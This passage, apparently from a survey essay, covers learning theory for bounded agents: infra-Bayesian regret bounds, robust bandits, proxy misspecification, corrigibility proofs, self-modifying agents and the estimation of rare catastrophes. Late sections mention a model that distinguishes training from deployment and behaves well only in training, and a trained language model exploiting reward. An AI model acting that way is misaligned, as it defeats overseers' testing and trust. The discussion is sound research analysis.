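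Learning theorists usually rule traps out, for example by resetting the environment after each episode. Kosoy points out that ruling them out is especially hard to justify when there are other agents, because they have memories. A customer whom the agent has cheated does not go back to trusting it. Traps also make it NP-hard to plan optimally under a known prior. In earlier work, Kosoy let the agent hand control to a human adviser and proved a regret bound, assuming that the adviser never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action. The agent then depends on the adviser's knowledge of where the traps are.

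Learning can be very slow even if the agent can undo every mistake. Suppose it enters a 40-bit password one bit at a time. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and the right one earns 1 per step from then on. Describing this environment takes about 40 bits on top of the fixed rules, and the agent can get from any state to any other in about 40 steps. But each failed attempt eliminates only one of 2^40 passwords, so in 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion, the agent can try only 2.5% of them. By then it has probably earned nothing, and its expected regret is over a trillion. A regret bound of roughly description length × travel time × √T would allow only 40 × 40 × 2^20, or 1.7 billion, so it fails here.

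Kosoy proposes to fix this by changing the standard of comparison. No reasoning could reveal a random password, so it would be fairer to compare the agent with one that knows the rules of the game but also has to search for the password. Making this precise requires separating the structured part of an environment's description from the random part. The 2023 agenda suggests ways to do this but leaves the regret bound as an open problem.

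### When every hypothesis is false

The remaining difficulty is that learning becomes nonrealizable, meaning that none of the agent's hypotheses matches the true environment. A usable hypothesis has to take little compute, while the true environment contains people, other machines and the agent's own hardware. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe how this happens when two agents learn about each other. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class, but a strategy that does well against the whole class may have to lie outside it. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false.

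A Bayesian agent can then become confident of something untrue. Suppose one option always pays 0.8. The agent believes that a second option pays 1 with a fixed probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and at first considers the two equally likely. In fact the second option pays 1 for a thousand rounds and then nothing. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. After a thousand successes, the agent needs about a thousand failures before it has serious doubts. By then it has earned about 1,000, while the first option would have paid 1,600.

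A common response is to accept a regret bound with an extra term that grows with the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that this approach typically requires a hypothesis that is approximately right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions.

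### Hypotheses that leave something open

Their own approach, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to make no prediction about part of the world. For each action, an ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions that includes every mixture of its members. The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in its set and picks the action whose worst case is best.

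One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but not people. Suppose the robot can carry dishes through a busy corridor, where its probability of success is between 0.6 and 1 depending on how people behave, or take a longer route, where the probability is 0.75. The longer route has the better worst case, so the robot takes it.

The robot's knowledge guarantees it no more than 0.6 in the corridor. Averaging over the set would be simpler, but it might value the corridor at 0.8, and the robot would then use it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that any average leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees cover only environments that match something in the prior.

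Regret changes accordingly. Let M(a) be the set of distributions that hypothesis M allows after action a, and let r be the reward. The guaranteed value of a under M is

f_M(a) = min of E[r], over the distributions in M(a)

and the regret of a learner π over T rounds is

REG(π, M, T) = max over θ of (T · max f_M(a) − E[r_1 + … + r_T])

The inner maximum is over actions. The outer one is over every environment θ consistent with M, meaning that θ always draws the outcome of action a from some distribution in M(a). That distribution can change each time and can depend on everything the learner has done.

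The learner therefore competes with the best guarantee that M offers. If that guarantee is 0.75 per round and the robot earns 730 in 1,000 rounds, it falls short by 20. If people always step aside in the corridor, a robot that never tries the corridor has no regret under M, although it would have earned more there. A larger set of hypotheses makes the standard stricter. If the set includes the hypothesis "the corridor works at least 95% of the time" and that hypothesis is true, a learner with low regret has to earn nearly 0.95 per round.

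Appel and Kosoy's main theorem concerns an algorithm that first predicts the outcome of every action and then picks an action at random. It sets the probabilities so that the action is likely either to earn well or to reveal which hypotheses are false. For every hypothesis M that is true of the environment,

REG ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total inaccuracy of the predictions, α limits the total amount by which they overestimate reward, and each limit may fail with probability at most δ. The decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), is roughly the reward per round that the learner may have to give up because some hypotheses are too close to its predictions to rule out.

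The predictions can come from a betting market, an idea partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are inaccurate. Another bettor profits when rewards fall short of the predictions. The market sets its odds so that total wealth never changes, and since no bettor can win more than that total, both kinds of error are limited. With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5 and α about 5,400. If dec(ε) equals ε, the bound is about 15,000, or 0.015 per round.

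This guarantee requires only that some hypothesis be a true partial description of the environment. As a partial converse, if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can keep its regret below T^α for any fixed α < 1. For episodic tasks with a limited number of states, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that grows as √T, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

The theorem doesn't account for computing time, and the algorithm for episodes isn't efficient. The theorem also excludes most traps. Since M(a) is the same in every round, the best guarantee has to remain available whatever the agent has done, which is not true for a robot that breaks its arm in the first round. Irreversible steps can occur only within an episode that ends in a reset.

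### Which cases have fast learners?

Kosoy and Pathak study computing time for robust bandits. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees only the outcome of its choice. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis allows a set of distributions for each arm, and an adversary picks from the set.

They find a polynomial-time learner when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, let an arm be a number x between −1 and 1, and an outcome a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1. The hypothesis requires y₁ to average x/2 and lets the adversary choose y₂, which is the reward. With x = 0, the adversary can push the reward down to −1. With x = 1, y₁ must average 0.5, so y₂ can't average less than −0.87. The learner has to discover which arms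 restrict the adversary this way.

The learner represents its rough estimate of the equations as an ellipsoid and chooses an arm that looks best according to an optimistic score. It plays that arm until the average outcome deviates too much from the estimate, then updates the estimate. The number of updates grows only as log T. Each block of rounds between updates adds at most about λ to the regret, where the designer sets λ, and each round adds about 1/λ. With λ = √T, the total regret grows as √T apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better. Kosoy and Pathak first obtained a bound of T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants.

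The proof requires that no solution set come close to merely touching the edge of the outcome ball, and the regret bound gets worse as this margin shrinks. Small changes to the problem also make it intractable. Unless fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem in NP, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee regret below a fixed power of T smaller than T if

- the outcomes form a simplex (non-negative numbers that add up to 1) instead of a ball,
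- the arms form a general shape with flat faces, such as a cube in many dimensions, or
- the coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

In all three cases, planning is hard even when the hypothesis is known, and a fast learner with low regret would make it easy. One could simulate the worst adversary for that hypothesis, run the learner against it, and take the arm from a random round, which would probably be close to the best. For the cube, Kosoy and Pathak build a hypothesis from a network of points and lines. Each corner of the cube divides the points into two groups, and the adversary is weakest at the corner where the most lines run between the groups. Finding that corner is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

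Easy planning isn't enough either. In another of their constructions, each hypothesis corresponds to a group of k points, and the best arm is simply that group. The adversary shows the learner the same network in every round. If the network contains a group of k points that are all joined to each other, low regret requires the learner to find such a group, which is NP-hard. Unlike the agent in the password game, which lacked information, this learner sees the whole network in the first round and lacks only the time to search it.

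### A small infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working prototype of an infra-Bayesian agent. When its hypotheses specify every probability exactly, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent. In one test, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process may change the probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward, and it won't switch even if arm 1 does better for a long time. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would make the same choice.

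The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the problem tested its choice without requiring it to learn.

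The most informative test has two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that choose greedily.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
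| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage here depends on a very wrong prior. The regret figures imply that each pull of the dangerous arm in a risky world adds 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding that arm in a safe world adds 0.4. A Bayesian agent therefore has reason to avoid the arm once it assigns a risky world a probability above 4%. The last two rows show the regret from preparing for the worst in a world that is usually safe. The loss of 1,000 is also not a trap in the strict sense, since the next round proceeds as usual.

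The prototype handles only problems whose state does not change, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also report that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it does not achieve the theorems' √T rates.

### Planning on a budget

To apply any of this to a bounded agent, Kosoy wants what *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls a "frugal" universal prior. It should describe a wide range of real environments yet allow near-optimal planning in polynomial time.

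The set of all short, fast programs is rich enough, but planning with it is too hard. Kosoy therefore looks for languages that describe environments in ways that make planning easier. One candidate builds environments from parts that don't interact and from processes on different timescales. If the 20 objects with ten positions each don't affect one another, the agent can solve 20 small problems instead of one with 10^20 states. The best policy for any environment in this language can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description. But many real environments have parts that interact, and nobody has shown that this language, or any other, is rich enough.

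The agenda's other proposal is a metacognitive agent, which can run any program and observe the output as well as act on the world. It therefore learns about computations much as it learns about anything else. Suppose the agent has the wiring diagram of the two buttons and a simulator. It may be unable to predict by reasoning alone which button is fatal, but it can run the simulation before pressing either. Running a program seldom does irreversible harm, so the agent can explore computations by trial and error even when it can't explore the world that way. Unlike a logical inductor, it would also choose which computations to perform.

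No program can predict the output of all others, so the agent's hypotheses about computations can never be complete. Sets of distributions are a natural way to express what those hypotheses leave open. Kosoy suggests building on methods that learn a simple machine from queries about its behaviour, but this is a research plan that hasn't yet produced a theorem. It also doesn't remove every trap. An agent with no wiring diagram can't find out which button is safe, however many simulations it runs. On a machine with deadlines, a simulation that takes too long can itself cause irreversible harm.

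### An agent inside a universal computer

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the agent's size differently. Their world is a computer that can run any program and is made of cells that change according to their neighbours. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. An agent is a program that occupies a finite region of this world, so its capacity is limited however large the designer makes it, and it can only partly observe an environment with infinitely many states. This limit follows from the agent being inside the world, whereas Russell and Subramanian's designer has to specify a machine.

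Lewandowski and colleagues propose that such an agent should maximise its "interactivity", instead of asking how much reward it can guarantee. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that generates it when given the agent's past. An agent that outputs a thousand zeros scores about zero, because both programs are short. An agent that outputs a thousand coin flips also scores about zero, because knowing the past doesn't shorten the program. An agent that repeats a random 1,000-bit string from its own past scores about 1,000, but it has to store the string. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that under a practical version of the measure, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

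This second result resembles Russell and Subramanian's suspicion that a learner on a small machine may have no stable best program. The support is weaker than it seems, because the practical measure compares the agent's predictions with those of a copy that has stopped learning, so it is zero by definition if the agent also stops learning. The researchers call the link between interactivity and adaptability speculative. In their experiments, networks with the nonlinear units common in deep learning failed to sustain interactivity, while purely linear networks did better as they got deeper. So far, the theory gives designers no counterpart to a regret bound for predicting how an agent will perform at a given task.

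### Does a suitable prior exist?

The frugal prior may not exist. Any class of environments rich enough to be useful might also include some that encode hard problems, as happened when Kosoy and Pathak replaced a ball with a cube. Hirahara and Nanashima's universal predictor doesn't settle the question, because it depends on an assumption that conflicts with most of cryptography, and because an agent has to do more than predict.

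Kosoy replies, in an interview with Will Petillo, that neural networks already succeed on a great many real problems, even though in some situations it is provably infeasible for one network to learn what another computes. Kosoy thinks the simplest explanation is that real problems mostly belong to some class that is both rich and learnable, and that deep learning works on this class. Nobody has described this class mathematically, apart from results for very simple networks.

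The success of neural networks is good evidence that the world has structure that fast algorithms can exploit. It is weaker evidence for a single prior with a regret bound. Networks might succeed through many partial regularities, each useful for some tasks, with no compact description that covers them all. Their successes are also mostly average results on the kinds of problem people chose to try, whereas a regret bound has to hold for every environment in the class. Until someone describes that class, a designer can train a network that performs well but can't state which environments a theorem about it would cover.

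## Is the best program for a machine also a safe one?

The designer supplies the utility function U, which may leave out some kind of harm. The best program then gains no utility by preventing that harm. On a machine that is short of time, it often loses utility by doing so, because prevention takes time away from something that U rewards.

A hypothetical mail sorter, similar to the one Russell and Subramanian studied, has a single network that takes 5 seconds to read a letter and has a quality of 0.5. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. If the network hasn't read the current letter by then, that letter goes to a reject bin, which is harmless and worth 0. The network finishes in time for half of the letters, so the program scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

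Now suppose a few letters contain batteries that could catch fire in the rollers, and a one-second scan detects them. If the program runs the scan first, the network finishes at 6 seconds, which is in time for only 40% of the letters, and the score falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. U counts only correctly sorted letters, so the bounded-optimal program omits the scan.

Running the scan after the network wouldn't lower the score, because the machine keeps the network's answer. But a fifth of the letters the machine sorts would then go through before the scan finished. And holding back a letter that failed the scan would lower the score, so the best program would ignore the scan's result.

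### Adding the harm to the utility function

The designer could include fires in U. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains a dangerous battery, and a fire is as bad as H missorted letters. Without the scan, the machine sorts half of all letters, so fires reduce the score by 0.5 × H/10,000 per letter. The scan reduces the score by 0.05 per letter, so the best program includes the scan if H is above about 1,000.

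The designer now has to estimate both numbers, and rare harms are especially hard to estimate. If a fire is as bad as 1,500 missorted letters, the scan is worth the time it takes. But if the designer wrongly believes that only one letter in 20,000 is dangerous, the best program under that belief omits the scan.

The designer also has to anticipate fires. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which can't provide for every situation, and argues that mistakes in reward functions are a fundamental problem, not merely a result of poor engineering.

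In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. A machine maximises a proxy, a utility function in which the designer has included only some of those attributes. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

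Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose the quantities start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and can't fall below 0. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the machine raises these two equally, the total climbs to 20, when all four quantities are 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach 0.

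Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can exceed any amount if a missing attribute can fall low enough. The result requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. In the mail sorter, the limited resource is time and the missing attribute is fire safety. Their theorems concern states of the world, but the same reasoning applies to programs whenever dropping a check frees time for something that raises U.

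### Restricting the set of programs

The designer could instead leave U alone and consider only programs that satisfy a safety condition, such as "never route a letter that the scan has not cleared". If S is the set of such programs, the designer looks for

l_safe = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in S

In the example, this program runs the scan and then the network, and it scores 0.20, which is 0.05 less than without the condition. The designer doesn't have to decide how bad a fire is, but must state the condition precisely. The condition doesn't protect against harms it doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine holds every missing attribute at its starting value, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when the missing attributes are numerous and unknown.

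On a small machine, there may be no useful program that satisfies the condition. Suppose the next letter always arrives within 5.5 seconds. The scan and the network together take 6 seconds, so no program in S ever sorts a letter. Proving this about the machine is useful because the designer can then stop looking for a better program and change the hardware, the scan or the speed of the feed. A machine twice as fast would finish both steps in 3 seconds and, if the arrival times are uniform, score 0.23.

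The proof is easy for the sorter, but for a general-purpose computer it would require a kind of lower bound on computation that theorists can rarely prove.

The designer also has to show that S contains a particular program. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate certain safety conditions. As with the automatic gates for self-improvement, a time limit removes the obstacle, because a randomized algorithm can certify in polynomial time that an agent is safe over a fixed, finite period.

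Nayebi's own design combines the two repairs. The agent has separate utility functions for deferring to people, preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on any of the others. Nayebi proves that such an agent lets people correct it or switch it off, and also proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the agent has learned these functions with small errors and plans slightly suboptimally.

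A reader of Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, objected that an agent that ranks expected values this way will in practice consider only the first priority. In the mail sorter, for example, a program that rejected every letter would beat one whose scan missed one battery in a million. Nayebi replied that the safety functions check only the current step, for example whether the agent has waited for approval. This works for conditions that an agent can meet with certainty, such as finishing the scan, but the mail sorter can't guarantee that no fire will start.

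### The cost of agreeing on objectives

Both repairs require people to convey to a machine what they care about. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, measures how much communication this takes. N agents, some of them human, start with different beliefs about M tasks. Each task has at most D possible states and an objective that gives every state a value from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, their expected values for every objective are within ε of each other.

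For agents with unlimited computing power, on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages are enough. Theorem 2 covers bounded agents, who learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. They can reach agreement in time

O(M · T · [B^(N²Dk) + B^(9M²N⁷/(δ₂ε)²)]), where k = ln(3MN²D/δ₁)/ln(1/α)

T is the total time the agents need to draw one sample and evaluate one state each. The noise in the messages depends on α, which lies between ε/50 and ε/40. B, the number of branches at each point in a tree of samples, must be at least 1/α. The agents fail to find a common starting belief with probability at most δ₁ and fail to agree afterwards with probability at most δ₂, where δ₁ + δ₂ < δ. The paper has the fraction in the first logarithm the other way up, which would make the exponent negative.

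Suppose two agents already share a starting belief, have one task, and accept the very loose standard of ε = δ = 1/2. Ignoring constants, agents with unlimited computing power need about 2,000 messages. The bound for bounded agents is at least 80^18,432, a number with about 35,000 digits.

This is an upper bound, so agreement might take much less time. Nayebi also proves a lower bound for methods that use such sampling trees. For some pairs of agents whose beliefs differ by a small amount ν, these methods need on the order of 1/ν samples. If the agents disagree only about one very rare state, so that ν is e^(−100), that is over 10^43 samples. But the lower bound doesn't cover methods that let a person who knows about the rare state mention it.

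The lower bound that applies to every method is only on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. For two agents, 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, this is about 27,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes. It becomes impractically large only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous. The theorems therefore show that limited computation can make agreement vastly harder to reach, but not that it always does. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, since the sorter and its designer could agree about the risk of fire and both be wrong.

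### Agents that rewrite themselves

If an agent can change its own program, a guarantee about the original may not cover the replacement. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) models an agent that, at each step, chooses an action and the policy that will make the next step's choices. Each step gives a utility between 0 and 1, and utility n steps in the future is multiplied by γⁿ, with γ below 1. The largest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

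Their imperfect optimiser starts with an expected total within ε of the best possible. By step t, however, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

A loss of x at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · x at the start. The starting loss is at most ε, so x can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.27 at step 101 and about 2 at step 301, and it reaches 100 shortly before step 690. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the limit. With these numbers, it acts perfectly for 688 steps and then switches to policies that earn nothing, but its loss measured from the start is less than 0.1 out of 100.

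Imperfect knowledge doesn't have this effect. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, beliefs or discount rate never adopts a policy that is worse by its own standards, so the limit on its loss stays the same over time. The limit isn't always small, though. When γ is 0.99, the limit is 0.2 out of 100 for an error of 0.001 in the utility of each step, but 18 for an error of 0.001 in the agent's probabilities.

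The exponential decay depends on both discounting and a guarantee that applies only at the first step. A fixed program with a step counter could also satisfy this guarantee by working perfectly for 688 steps and then stopping. Tětek and colleagues avoid this in their comparison by treating agents that can't modify themselves as within ε of the best in every situation. If every new policy also had to be within ε of the best when it took over, the loss would never exceed ε. The same is true of an agent with a fixed lifetime and no discounting.

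The model also lets the agent modify itself in any way at any time, and it includes nobody who could correct the agent. Tětek and colleagues note that their analysis covers the worst case and that real agents need not decay this way. Even so, a designer who discounts the future in U should expect late failures to have very little effect on V.

### Do limits make an agent safer?

Bounded agents can seem too weak to exploit mistakes in U, and therefore safer than ideal ones. Some AI safety researchers want to use limits deliberately, by building systems that are very good at one job, as AlphaFold is at predicting protein structures, but lack the abilities that a catastrophe would require.

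The content recommender example gives this view some support. A machine that stopped when all four values were 5 would leave the total at 20, while a stronger one would reduce it to 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small amount of optimisation raises true utility if the proxy contains the attributes that currently gain the most from extra resources and the machine wastes nothing. The improvement can continue if people keep updating the proxy and the machine changes the world slowly enough between updates.

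These conditions can easily fail. If the four values start at 7, 7, 1 and 1, the same proxy lowers the total from the first step, however weak the machine is. A wasteful machine might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and in the worst case people can avoid a loss only by switching it off immediately. A machine with little computing power may be more likely to waste resources because it can't search for efficient trade-offs. The theorem also limits how much the machine changes between updates, not how much it computes, and a very simple program can change a lot in a short time.

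A limit on behaviour can also be looser than it appears. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising it for departing too far from a model that imitates people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this penalty may not prevent the trained model from doing things those people would never do. In a new kind of situation, an ideal Bayesian imitator must assign some probability to people following a simple rule, such as maximising reward from then on. A trained agent can therefore follow that rule for only a modest penalty. More examples of human behaviour hardly help, because simple new situations keep arising.

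Cohen and colleagues trained a real language model in this way and found that it exploited simple behaviours to which the imitator still assigned some probability. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. The ideal imitator in the theorem needs far more computation than any machine has, so limited computation would prevent that exact failure, but not necessarily similar failures that need less computation.

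The mail sorter shows that scarce computation can make the best program less safe even when U is correct. Suppose a fire is as bad as 500 missorted letters, and one letter in 10,000 is dangerous. On the original machine, the best program omits the scan, because the scan is worthwhile only if a fire is at least as bad as about 1,000 missorted letters. On a machine ten times as fast, the scan lowers the score by only 0.005 and the threshold falls to about 50, so the best program includes the scan.

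Using a smaller machine can rule out both careful checks and dangerous plans. But to rely on this for safety, a designer would have to prove that no program on the machine can carry out a dangerous plan, which requires another lower bound on computation. It is often easier to limit what the machine can physically do. If the rollers get no power until the scanner closes a switch, the sorter can't route an unscanned letter, whatever program it runs.

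## What does good average performance say about rare catastrophes?

The mail sorter's best program omits the battery scan when fires are rare enough or mild enough. The same arithmetic applies to much worse events, and the best program can be one that causes many disasters over its lifetime.

Suppose a machine handles many separate episodes, and one in a million contains a hazard that leads to a loss of 1,000. A check would prevent the loss, but the time it takes lowers the score by 0.05 in every episode. The check saves an average of 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 per episode, so the bounded-optimal program omits it. Over 100 million episodes, this program fails to prevent about 100 disasters. The check would raise the average score only if the loss exceeded 50,000.

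If these numbers are right, omitting the check is better, because the disasters lose 100,000 points in total, while 100 million checks would lose 5 million. Anyone who objects must think that a disaster loses more than 1,000 points or that the losses don't simply add up. They don't if the first disaster ends the deployment. Suppose each episode earns 1 point. Without the check, the machine lasts about a million episodes on average and earns about a million points. With the check, it lasts for all 100 million and earns 95 million. A designer would therefore include the check when computing V over the whole deployment, but not when scoring each episode separately.

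A program that learns from sampled episodes may lack the check even if the loss is enormous. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) points out that training may never sample a rare event with a very large loss. With 100,000 training episodes, there is a 90% chance that the hazard never appears. In that case, training does nothing to make the program guard against it, whether the loss is 1,000 or a billion.

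### How many clean tests are enough?

A program that causes a disaster with probability p per episode gets through n independent episodes without one with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If the chance of disaster is one in a million per episode, the chance of seeing no disasters in three million independent episodes is about 5%. Three million episodes without a disaster therefore give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. If one disaster occurs during the test, the designer needs about 4.7 million episodes in total for the same confidence.

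But a rate just below one in a million still allows almost 100 disasters in 100 million episodes. To keep the chance of any disaster in the whole deployment below 1%, the rate has to be below about one in 10 billion. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30 billion episodes without a disaster, 300 times as many as in the deployment.

A test without disasters is weaker evidence of safety when the designer is choosing among many programs. If a designer tests 100 programs that each cause a disaster once in a million episodes, about five of them will get through three million episodes without one by luck. To be 95% sure that none of the 100 will pass by luck, the designer has to test each one for about 7.6 million episodes.

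The calculation also assumes that deployment resembles the test. If the hazard is 100 times as common in deployment, three million clean episodes support an upper limit of one disaster per 10,000 episodes. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that people may deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They also consider a model that uses clues to distinguish training from deployment and behaves well only in training. If such a model treats tests like training, no amount of testing would reveal the problem.

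### Giving rare harm more weight

A designer can replace the average over environments with the minimum and look for the program

l_min = argmax over l of [min over E in **E** of V(l, M, E)]

Suppose an episode is worth 1 point in ordinary conditions, and the hazard reduces that to −999 unless the program runs the check. In a third environment, an earthquake destroys the machine whatever the program does.

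| Program | Ordinary | Hazard | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 1 | −999 | −1,000 |
| With the check | 0.95 | 0.95 | −1,000 |

If the class contains only the first two environments, the program with the check has a minimum of 0.95 and the other has a minimum of −999. Adding the earthquake lowers both minimums to −1,000, so the criterion can no longer distinguish the two programs from each other or from a program that does nothing. A single environment in which every program fails is enough to cause this.

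The designer can avoid the tie by minimising the largest regret, where regret is how far a program falls short of the best program for the same environment. The earthquake then adds nothing to any program's regret. The largest regret is 0.05 with the check and 999.95 without it. However, neither the minimum nor the largest regret depends on probability. Both criteria would keep the check even if the hazard arose once in 10^30 episodes, and a designer who adds enough far-fetched hazards may end up with a program that does little except check for them. The infra-Bayesian approach is a compromise that can keep the probabilities the designer trusts and take the worst case over the rest.

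For a short list of environments, we can find an agent's minimum performance by evaluating it once in each. But 100 yes-or-no facts about the world give 2^100 environments, and finding the worst one can be NP-hard, as it is for the neural network verification problem that Katz and colleagues studied. Planning for the worst case is feasible when the agent sees the full state and the worst case can be chosen independently at each state, but it is NP-hard in general when the uncertainties at different states are linked.

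Another approach keeps the average but limits the probability of harm:

maximise V(l, M, **E**) over l, subject to P(harm) ≤ δ

With δ at one in 10 million, the program without the check breaks the limit. A program that runs the check in a random 90% of episodes just meets it and gives up only 0.045 per episode. The designer has to choose δ with the length of the deployment in mind, because N episodes at this limit can have a total chance of harm as high as

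1 − (1 − δ)^N

If each episode independently has a one in 10 million chance of catastrophe, at least one catastrophe is almost certain over 100 million episodes. A limit on that chance also counts every harm equally, so a program gains nothing by making its rare disasters smaller.

If the agent sees the full state and the designer knows the probabilities, the designer can find the best policy within the limit δ in polynomial time by linear programming, because the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is an expected value. A designer who can only run the program and watch needs about 3/δ test episodes, none of which reaches a harmful state, to check that the program meets the limit.

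A tail average takes account of both the size and the probability of a loss. It is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. For a loss L, it equals

min over t of (t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α)

where the best t is roughly the loss that separates the worst cases from the rest. When α is 1%, the tail average without the check is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. With the check, every episode loses 0.05, so the tail average is 0.05 and the check is worthwhile. This holds whenever α is below 2%. At α = 1, the tail average is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst possible loss.

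Tail averages complicate planning because the best next action can depend on how much the agent has already lost. Dynamic programming must then store a separate entry for each possible running total of losses, so 1,000 totals make the table 1,000 times as large. Estimating a tail average from samples is also no easier than estimating the disaster rate. A test of 100,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no disaster. If it contains none, the estimated tail average without the check is 0 for every α.

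### Estimating what ordinary tests miss

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studies how to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary testing. Wu and Hilton call this low-probability estimation. They observe that when an event's probability is far below 1/n, the event almost never appears in n samples, so the estimate is almost always zero whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

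One study tried to estimate how often a random input would make each of three small language models produce a particular token. The true probabilities, measured with about 4 billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change:

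P(event) = average over x from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, and 0 otherwise]

Here p is the original distribution. If q makes the triggering inputs 100,000 times as likely, an event with probability one in a million occurs in 10% of samples, and each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. The other approach was to extrapolate from the model's internal activations. One such method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,000 runs give about 4 billion artificial samples. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

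Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

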